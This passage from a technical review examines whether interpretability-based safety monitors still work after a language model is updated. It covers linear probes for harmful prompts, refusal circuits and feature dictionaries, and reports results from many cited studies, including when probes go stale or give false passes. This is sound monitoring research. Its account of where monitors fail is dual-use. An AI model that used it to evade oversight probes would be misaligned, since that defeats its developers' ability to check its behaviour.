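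In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a probe measures one direction and ignores the 4,095 perpendicular to it. Lee and Kondor call the directions that a set of probes can't measure its probe-invisible subspace. Most random movements of the activations fall almost entirely within this subspace. Shire and Kim calculate that the cosine between a probe's direction and a random one in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute value of about 0.012, so a random movement of 10 units typically shifts the activations only about 0.12 units along the probe's direction.

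Training doesn't move activations at random, though. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on safety examples. The general training moved the average harmless activation by 29 units (standard deviations of the individual coordinates), of which only about 0.04 lay along the probe's direction. The safety training moved it by 51 units, about 2.1 of them along the probe. Recall at the frozen threshold rose by 4 percentage points after the general training and 27 after the safety training. Even the safety training moved the activations nearly at right angles to the probe, but the movement was large enough that the small part along the probe mattered. Safety training would plausibly disturb a harmfulness probe in particular, since it targets the distinction the probe detects.

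A shift in a model's internal representations can matter even if it doesn't change the probe's score. If a new model represents an additional danger along a direction that the probe ignores, the probe will miss it.

### Lost information and unused information

An update might also remove the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts, so that the two clouds coincide. The frozen probe's AUC would then be 0.5, and its recall would equal its false-alarm rate. A 90° turn would produce the same figures, so a researcher has to fit a new probe on the new model to tell the two cases apart. The new probe's AUC returns to 0.92 after a turn but stays at 0.5 if the information is gone.

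Intermediate cases are harder to interpret. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of a probe refitted at each stage fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The paper cautions against attributing the refitted probe's loss to vanished information and the rest of the frozen probe's loss to a turn. A linear probe can also do worse because the model has encoded the same information in a form that no linear probe can read.

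The remaining possibility is that the information stays where it was but the later layers stop using it. The probe's score, $w \cdot a(x) + b$, does not depend on what happens after the chosen layer, so the score, the AUC and the recall are all unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a model merely represents from information that its later computation uses, and recommends removing or altering the information to see whether the behaviour changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, a probe could read the count from certain final-layer activations even though replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models.

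Whether this is a fault depends on what the check is for. A probe that screens prompts only has to recognise harmful ones, which it can do even if the model doesn't use that information. An evaluator who takes the same probe as evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests needs the information to affect the model's behaviour. If it no longer does, the probe gives a false pass, much like the test that checked that `withdraw` called `within_limit` but not whether it used the answer.

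### Where the comparison with code breaks down

The two faults of white-box tests both have close counterparts in a neural network. The comparison is weaker in other respects, partly because the programmer who wrote the test knew what `within_limit` did, while a researcher gets $w$ by fitting it to labelled prompts. It may therefore pick up anything else that distinguished the two groups. At their default threshold, the probes that Tsatsos fitted on base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Such a probe is partly wrong before any update, and if its accuracy later falls, the model may have changed how it handles alarming words rather than how it represents harm.

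A programmer's edit is also easy to inspect, since someone who removes `within_limit` can search for every test that mentions it. Fine-tuning can change millions or billions of weights at once, and a developer can't tell from reading the changes which probes to check again. But the damage from fine-tuning can be partial. Deleting a routine breaks every call to it, whereas in the example above a 30° turn lowers a probe's AUC by 0.03.

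A check of a model's internals also lacks a specification like the bank's rule, which settles whether a failed test of `withdraw` is a false failure. For a probe that detects harmful prompts, a set of labelled prompts can serve the same purpose, at least as far as people agree on the labels. Properties such as deception are much harder to check this way. If alarms drop, an evaluator may have no independent record to show whether the model became more honest or the probe stopped detecting deception.

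The last difference is that most of the broken Java tests in the study by Pinto and colleagues failed to compile, whereas a probe returns a number for any activation of the right length. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe fitted on one would run on the other without an error message, even though separate training gave the two models unrelated coordinates. If an update lowers all of a probe's scores, the probe stops flagging prompts, just as it would if users had stopped sending harmful ones. As Duan points out, this kind of failure goes unnoticed until someone measures the probe's accuracy again.

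## Does a retrained model do the same thing in the same way?

A reader can see from the code that one of the two correct versions of `withdraw` calls `within_limit` and the other compares the numbers itself. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether two models reach the same answers by the same method. If retraining rarely changed the method, most checks of a model's internals would still work afterward.

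### Two ways to recognise a permutation

The cleanest evidence comes from a task simple enough to program by hand. A model receives ten whole numbers from 1 to 10 and says whether every number from 1 to 10 is there. It could sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10, or it could look for duplicates, since ten numbers without a duplicate must include all ten possible values. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote four algorithms that sort and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built a small network for each. They generated 100 variants of each network, with different weights and layouts but the same algorithm. Each of the 600 variants was right at least 96% of the time.

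Sun and Toneva call two models interpretively equivalent if they carry out the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. To estimate this for models A and B, they take two variants of A and one of B, and check whether the first A variant's activations are closer to those of the second A variant or the B variant. "Closer" means that a linear map converts one set of activations into the other with less error. They repeat the comparison many times, including with A and B swapped. If both models use the same algorithm, the closer variant should come from each model about equally often, which gives a score, called congruity, near 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other, congruity is 0.

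Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Because the measure allows for any linear map, the second figure can't be due to a change of coordinates like the one in Lee and Kondor's theorem, so the sorting and counting models do compute differently. A white-box test for a sorted list among the activations would presumably fail all 200 counting models, although they do the job just as well.

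Sun and Toneva also tried the method on language models that other researchers had trained. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". Earlier circuit studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, share one circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models, a family trained for research, share a different one. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2. The Pythia models that scored high with one another ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so size seems to matter less here than family.

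Even so, a list of components made for one Pythia model wouldn't work for another, because the larger models use more components to carry out the same algorithm. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to study how training produces behaviour. The paper notes that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. Such a study can't show whether the circuit it found exists in the next version of the model.

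The congruity method is also limited in practice because making variants of a language model requires knowing which components don't matter for the task. Sun and Toneva identified these components from the published circuits, so their results depend on those circuits being right.

### Which circuit is the circuit?

A model may not have one right circuit for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They removed everything outside a candidate circuit and counted the circuit as perfect if it still gave the right answer every time.

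They found 85 perfect circuits in this one network. When they read each circuit as a series of logic gates, an average of about 536 readings per circuit fitted the activations. Different readings are possible because XOR can be built in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are the same function but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that behaved like their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether. One algorithm can therefore fit many parts of a network, just as one circuit can fit many algorithms. They call this non-identifiability,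 a term from statistics for cases in which the data fit more than one explanation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Language models must learn an enormous number of functions, so the counts from toy networks may not carry over. They accept this, but reply that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scale.

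One recent experiment suggests that a retrained model doesn't do the same thing in the same way. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3-8B, before any safety training, for small sets of feed-forward neurons (circuits) that could produce refusals of harmful requests by themselves. Each circuit held less than 1% of the neurons. When they ran the search several times on the same model, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26. The overlap is the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them, so two circuits of 100 neurons each would share about 41. However, these circuits may not reflect how the model normally decides whether to refuse. The one they examined most closely refused 100% of a set of harmful requests, while the whole model refused 48%.

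An evaluator who searches for a circuit from scratch before and after an update could find an overlap of 0.26 even if the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues started each search from the circuit found in the previous version. As safety training went on, the overlap between circuits in consecutive saved versions fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the overlap between the original circuit and later ones was about 0.60. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.26, because starting from the old circuit makes the search more likely to find it again. But the fall over time suggests that the circuits were changing.

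A circuit can also differ because the researcher used different example prompts to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the result unpredictably. To prevent this, they rerun the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that nearly every run selects. They can then guarantee, with a stated confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples won't change which components they keep. On GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the model, but it helps rule out the choice of examples as the reason two versions' circuits differ.

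### What fine-tuning leaves in place

GPT-2 and Pythia started from separate random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a working model. The early studies found that fine-tuning mostly reuses the mechanisms already in that model.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small models whose abilities they knew in advance. Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and its developer fine-tunes it to count the b's, using only strings with exactly one more b than a. The model can succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often left the original ability intact and added a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. They could bring the old behaviour back by removing a few weights or neurons, and could still recover the old answer from the activations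 with a linear probe.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B. They gave it sentences that placed objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. A circuit of 72 attention heads matched the full model's accuracy. They then tested the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B.

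| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%, so the old circuit survived. Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the circuit in the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which improved its performance. That probably wouldn't have worked if fine-tuning had changed the coordinates much.

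But the old circuit accounts for less than half of what the arithmetic training added. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B, and the 72 heads gained only 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the old ones. A check that required the old circuit to recover 85% of the model's performance would pass both models without detecting the hundred or so heads that had joined it. (The comparison covers attention heads only, because Prakash and colleagues left every feed-forward block in place.)

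### When the training targets the behaviour

None of the training in that table was about boxes, but safety training deliberately changes how a model responds to harmful requests, the same behavior many white-box checks are meant to monitor. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse. In the first, the model imitated example answers. In the second, the examples also included written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, ORPO, used pairs of answers and trained the model to be more likely to give the better one.

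For each resulting model, the researchers computed a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The three methods produced directions that differed from the base model's and from each other. In all three models, the directions from the first and third methods were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from the second.

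The components that most affected refusal also differed between training methods. Nguyen and colleagues patched one component at a time and measured how far this moved the model towards or away from refusing. In Llama, the strongest component after plain imitation was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a feed-forward block that strongly promoted refusal, and after ORPO, many feed-forward blocks each contributed a little. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the most influence after all three methods. One near the end of the network suppressed refusal after training with reasoning, whereas the top blocks promoted it after the other two methods.

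These models don't behave in quite the same way, so some of the differences between their circuits may reflect differences in behaviour. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama complied with 34.3% after plain imitation and 1.2% after ORPO. The closest match is in Qwen, which complied with 35.3% of another set after plain imitation and 36.6% after training with reasoning. But the first version refused 62.4% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the second refused only 24.0%. The training data also differed, since ORPO requires pairs of answers and used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000.

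The ranking of components was also unstable in some models. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings for Gemma correlated at only 0.45 after plain imitation and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a refusal circuit found after one kind of safety training will exist after another kind.

One possible predictor of the damage is how many weights an update changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper counts methods such as ORPO, which learn from fixed pairs of answers, as reinforcement learning.

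These percentages make reinforcement learning seem to change less than it does. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, in models stored in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. In that format, a weight of about 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding hides many smaller movements. The weights that did change were spread across nearly every part of the network. An update that changed 20% of the weights in every layer could affect any circuit, so an evaluator can't use a low count of changed weights to decide which checks are safe. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues found that ORPO left 77% of a Mistral model's weights unchanged, but in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, ORPO gave other models a refusal circuit unlike the one from plain imitation.

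### Old dictionaries on new models

A frozen feature dictionary can go wrong on a retrained model by failing to rebuild the model's activations or by rebuilding them from different features.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries made for a base model usually worked on its chat version (the model after training to converse), but not for every model they tried. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) later cited this work as evidence that dictionaries transfer, while *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* cites it as evidence that they are fragile. The two later papers' own results are easier to reconcile because the papers measure different things.

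Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. They measured the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionaries failed to explain. Changing the text from web pages to conversations raised this share by about 5%, even on the base model. Changing from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text rather than the retraining. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in their original training data.

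The dictionaries could still rebuild the activations, but often from different features. Galichin and colleagues compared the features active in each model on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. The overlap between the two sets of features was between 0.1 and 0.5. They call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly makes a model use its existing concepts in new situations and creates few new concepts.

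Refusal is again the clearest example. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B that responded most to harmful requests as opposed to harmless ones, first for the base model and then for the chat model. Only five features appeared on both lists. They then combined each list into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. An evaluator who used the base model to choose features to monitor would have chosen mostly the wrong ones for the chat model, even though the dictionary still worked. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the chat model has a template and the base model doesn't,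 so they had to read the activations at different tokens.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra compares activations before and after fine-tuning more directly. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, on four tasks, then measured the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, and between the values of the dictionary features computed from them. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

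| Training task | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Both measurements can be right, because the features that distinguish one prompt from another can change completely while the raw activation barely changes. Suppose an activation is (10, 1, 0) before training and (10, 0, 1) afterwards. The cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, because the large first number hasn't changed. But a dictionary usually subtracts an average activation first, which removes the first number if it is always about 10. If one feature depends on the second number and another on the third, the feature values go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine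 is 0.

A high cosine between old and new activations is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary-based check still works. A low cosine between feature values is harder to interpret, because a feature is zero until its input passes a threshold, and a tiny change in that input can switch it on or off. Some of the drop in the table may come from small changes that mean little. The result also comes from only one small model.

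Reinforcement learning seems to cause a milder version of the same drift. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied a fixed dictionary throughout a training run. By the end, the overlap between the active features and the original ones had fallen to 0.716. The unexplained share of the activations had scarcely moved, from 0.521 to 0.539. An evaluator who monitored only reconstruction would have noticed almost nothing. (The dictionary was a rough instrument from the start, since it left about half of the variation unexplained.)

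In both this experiment and Chopra's, the late layers changed most. The largest feature change under reinforcement learning was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The changes may also be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of the dictionary. If that is typical, many feature alarms would still work after an update. But an evaluator wouldn't know which ones without checking, and the features most likely to shift are those connected with whatever the developer was trying to change.

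Reconstruction sometimes fails too, as it did when the dictionary for the image model CLIP collapsed. Even when it succeeds, an overlap score can't show whether a feature now responds to the same concept in new prompts or its label has become wrong. To find out, someone has to read the passages that activate the feature in the new model and label it again.

### One dictionary for two models

A frozen dictionary can describe a new model only in terms of the old one's features. If retraining adds a concept, the dictionary has no direction for it and will either leave it unexplained or spread it over unrelated features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models.

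Researchers run the same text through models A and B and collect a pair of activations, $a_A$ and $a_B$, at each token. The crosscoder computes one list of feature values $f$ from the pair, and then rebuilds each activation with a separate set of directions:

$$\hat a_A = D_A f + c_A, \qquad \hat a_B = D_B f + c_B.$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are constant offsets. Each feature has one column in $D_A$ and one in $D_B$, which are its directions in the two models. Training is the same as for an ordinary dictionary, except that the features must reconstruct both models' activations.

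The lengths of a feature's two directions then show which models have it. The models share the feature if both directions are long, and only B has it if the direction in A has almost no length. The two directions don't have to be parallel, so if an update only turns the direction for "legal language" by 60°, the crosscoder can still represent it as one shared feature. A frozen dictionary would keep measuring along the old direction and pick up only half of the feature's strength.

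Galichin and colleagues recount that crosscoders trained on base and instruction-tuned models have found features for tool use and apologies that were specific to the tuned models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses a crosscoder to study training on reasoning tasks, and reports that this training repurposed shared features and suppressed features that only the base model used. The reuse agrees with the earlier studies, but a check that relied on a suppressed feature would have nothing left to detect.

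Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model, because the sparsity penalty can shrink the feature's direction in the other model if it contributes little to reconstruction there. Each pair of models needs its own crosscoder, trained on activations from both, and someone then has to label its features. A crosscoder can help show what an update changed, but it doesn't make the old alarm work on the new model.

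A list of changed features does not explain a change in behaviour either. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that a feature may affect the model's behaviour but have changed for reasons unrelated to the particular update, because almost any further training makes features drift. They recommend a placebo comparison. If a model refuses less after training on medical texts, an evaluator could train a second copy of the original model for equally long on unrelated material. Features that changed by the same amount in both copies are unlikely to be the cause. To test the others, the evaluator can restore a feature to its old level in the new model and see whether the refusals return.

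## Do probes made before an update still work after it?

A probe uses one direction at one layer, so it might survive changes that alter a circuit or leave a feature dictionary with the wrong labels. Two studies from 2026 tested this by applying frozen probes to updated models, and their results seem to conflict. Duan found that even a small adapter often makes a probe stale, while Tsatsos found that probes lost almost no performance after training that was probably much heavier.

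### Four probes and twelve updates

Duan first fitted four kinds of probe on each of two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One detects harmful requests, another detects personal information, and a third tells high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones in prompts built from matched templates. The fourth, called the refusal-compliance probe, separates safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Despite its name, it predicts whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model will refuse it.

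Duan fitted each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the training prompts, and then applied it unchanged to the updated models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. The other seven were fine-tunes: three LoRA adapters (trained on general instructions, on safety and on removing personal information), the same three merged into the weights, and a QLoRA adapter trained on safety. Three of the quantised versions weren't available for Gemma. That left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and subset, which Duan calls cells.

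Duan defined failure before the full run. A cell had a "big drop" if its AUC fell by at least 0.05, and was unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, other methods for weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
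| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning holds for any definition of a big drop with a cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, quantisation caused big drops in fewer than 7% of cells, while every kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%. Almost exactly the same cells failed with and without merging the adapter.

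The table doesn't fairly test Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging. The LoRA rows average over three kinds of training, while the QLoRA row covers only safety training, which may itself damage these probes more.

Which property the probe detected mattered about as much as the kind of update:

| Probe | Median AUC before | Big drop | Unusable | Median change in recall at 5% false alarms | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
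|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 28% | −13.8 points | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 4% | −8.7 points | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 4% | −6.9 points | −11.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | 8% | 0% | −1.7 points | −3.3 points |

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each probe's cells were quantised and almost none of those failed. Among the fine-tuned cells, at least 82% of the privacy cells had a big drop, compared with at most 12% of the XSTest cells. The privacy probes also account for about 179 of the 231 unusable cells, partly because they started closest to the 0.70 limit.

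Duan offers two possible reasons why the privacy probes are so fragile. First, the presence of personal information is a narrow property, which the model may encode in directions that training easily disturbs. Second, some of the adapters were trained to handle personal information differently. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because in a later experiment with three of the updates, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each, including those aimed at safety. The harmfulness probes lost AUC mainly after safety training, and only 0.017 after privacy training.

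The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUC, but nearly 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. The privacy probes lost less recall, probably because they had less to begin with. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUC of 0.848 catches only about 19% of positive examples at that rate. All the 1% figures are rough because Duan tested most probes on about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate means only one or two false alarms.

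### Predicting and repairing the damage

Duan fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cells to find out whether the models had lost the information or only encoded it differently. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so in most cases the information was still there and the old probe was measuring the wrong direction.

Duan then tried to repair the old probes without any labels. The method is to run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a matrix $A$ that converts each new activation $a'(x)$ into an approximation of the old one, $a(x)$. The frozen probe then scores the converted activation:

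$$s(x) = w \cdot A\,a'(x) + b.$$

Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 105 didn't need repair, and the matrix repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. The results were much better than this lenient standard required. The repaired privacy probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As controls, Duan tried random matrices and matrices fitted on mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the probes much worse.

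The repair takes little work because every probe at a given layer can share one matrix. It requires a copy of the old model, and developers still need some labelled prompts to check whether it worked.

Repairing a probe this way may also leave the alarm threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tested similar repairs on probes whose AUC had survived an update, and AUC stayed high afterwards. But the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the matrix, and in 13 of the 27 with another that allows only rotations and reflections. Duan's definitions of failure don't cover this kind of problem. Under them, none of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons would count as stale, although at the old threshold ten of the probes raised too many alarms and one raised too few.

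Duan also tested whether a developer could predict which probes would fail. The predictors used only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were in the original model's activations. Duan measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of damage is exactly right and 0 if it is no better than chance.

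| Left out of the predictor's training | Best simple average | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One kind of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The "simple average" predicts the damage from the average damage in similar cells, such as those with the same update and layer, and already does fairly well. The trained predictor helps most with an unfamiliar family of updates, and when a developer can recheck only 30% of the cells, it finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods do. It helps least with an unfamiliar model, which is the situation of a developer who has a new model and only published results to go on. The study included only two models, so the predictor could hardly have learned what makes one model's probes more fragile than another's.

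### Eight successors and one test set

Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models, which had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat version of the base model. The other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

All the probes separate the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos divided these into eight groups that share the same alarming words, fitted each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by memorising that "kill" usually appears in unsafe prompts. The table gives the average change in AUC and the angle by which the safety direction turned. (The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.)

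| Base model | AUC before | Distilled: change | Distilled: turn | Chat: change | Chat: turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

None of these changes comes near Duan's limit of 0.05, but the uncertainty is larger than the changes. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the uncertainty range includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that this range is too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training prompts. The agreement across eight successors is better evidence than any single row.

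The frozen probes also did not capture a small improvement in the models. A new probe fitted on the successor did better than the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. A developer who reuses the old probe may therefore keep last year's accuracy but get less than a new probe could achieve with the new model's activations.

The angle did not predict how well a probe would transfer. The safety direction turned by 30° to 35° in all four distilled models, but the probe did better on some and worse on others. To test whether the safety direction was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt began with "How". Distillation turned most of these by similar amounts, and in every family it turned the direction for prompt length further than the safety direction. Turns of about 30° therefore seem to be an ordinary result of distillation.

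The cosine rule for round clouds predicts that, at these angles, the frozen probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of each rotation was in directions the probes don't measure. That estimate is based on only four models, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

To see whether the result depended on XSTest, Tsatsos also tried the probes on OR-Bench, another public test set, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Before the updates, the probes were much less accurate there, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, and the updates changed these by −0.015 to +0.053. A classifier that saw only the text of the prompt reached 0.640, so some of the probes were detecting little more than wording. This may be one reason they transferred so well, since retraining a model doesn't change the words of the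 prompt, but Tsatsos did not test that explanation.

Thresholds were much less stable than AUC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Thresholds chosen on XSTest also failed on OR-Bench without any update, so anyone who moves a probe to a new model and new traffic faces both problems.

### Why the two studies disagree

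The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect a probe:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Update | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, chat training |
| Property | Four, one of them from XSTest | Unsafe prompts, from XSTest |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text |
| Token position | Last token | Average of the last eight tokens |
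| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts |

Nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same models, so any explanation is partly an inference. Update size looks like a weak explanation, because Duan's updates probably weren't larger: training a LoRA adapter is light compared with training on 800,000 examples. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain much either, since the worst loss was 0.030 when Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer.

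The property being probed is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies. Their results nearly agree on XSTest, the only dataset they share, where Duan's median change was −0.005, well within the range that Tsatsos found. Most of Duan's big drops came from probes for other properties, which Tsatsos didn't test.

Work on the step from base model to chat model supports this. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes probes that detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent. The probes worked at several levels of quantisation. But probes fitted on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate at most layers when applied to its chat version, although they stayed accurate at several later layers. XSTest probes lost almost no accuracy across the same kind of step.

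In a single experiment, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that old probes worked better for some properties than for others. They used questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They fitted probes to predict a base model's answers, then tested whether the same probes could predict its chat version's answers once a special prompt had got round its refusals. For countries and many questions about occupations, the old probes did about as well as new ones. For political figures and invented names, they often did much worse, though in many of those cases a new probe did badly too.

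However, some updates do make XSTest probes perform worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary frozen XSTest probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUC on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.080 to 0.098 on the 3-billion one. Quantisation alone reduced AUC by less than 0.005 on the larger model and by up to 0.036 on the smaller. The LoRA and QLoRA results overlap, which is another reason to doubt that QLoRA is especially harmful.

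The larger of those models is also one of Duan's, and both studies used the same six layers. Part of the disagreement may come from how they summarise results, because Bakker and Louizos report averages, which a few badly affected layers can pull down, while Duan reports medians. The studies also used different training data. Either way, the choice of XSTest can't be the whole reason Tsatsos's probes survived.

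### The token matters

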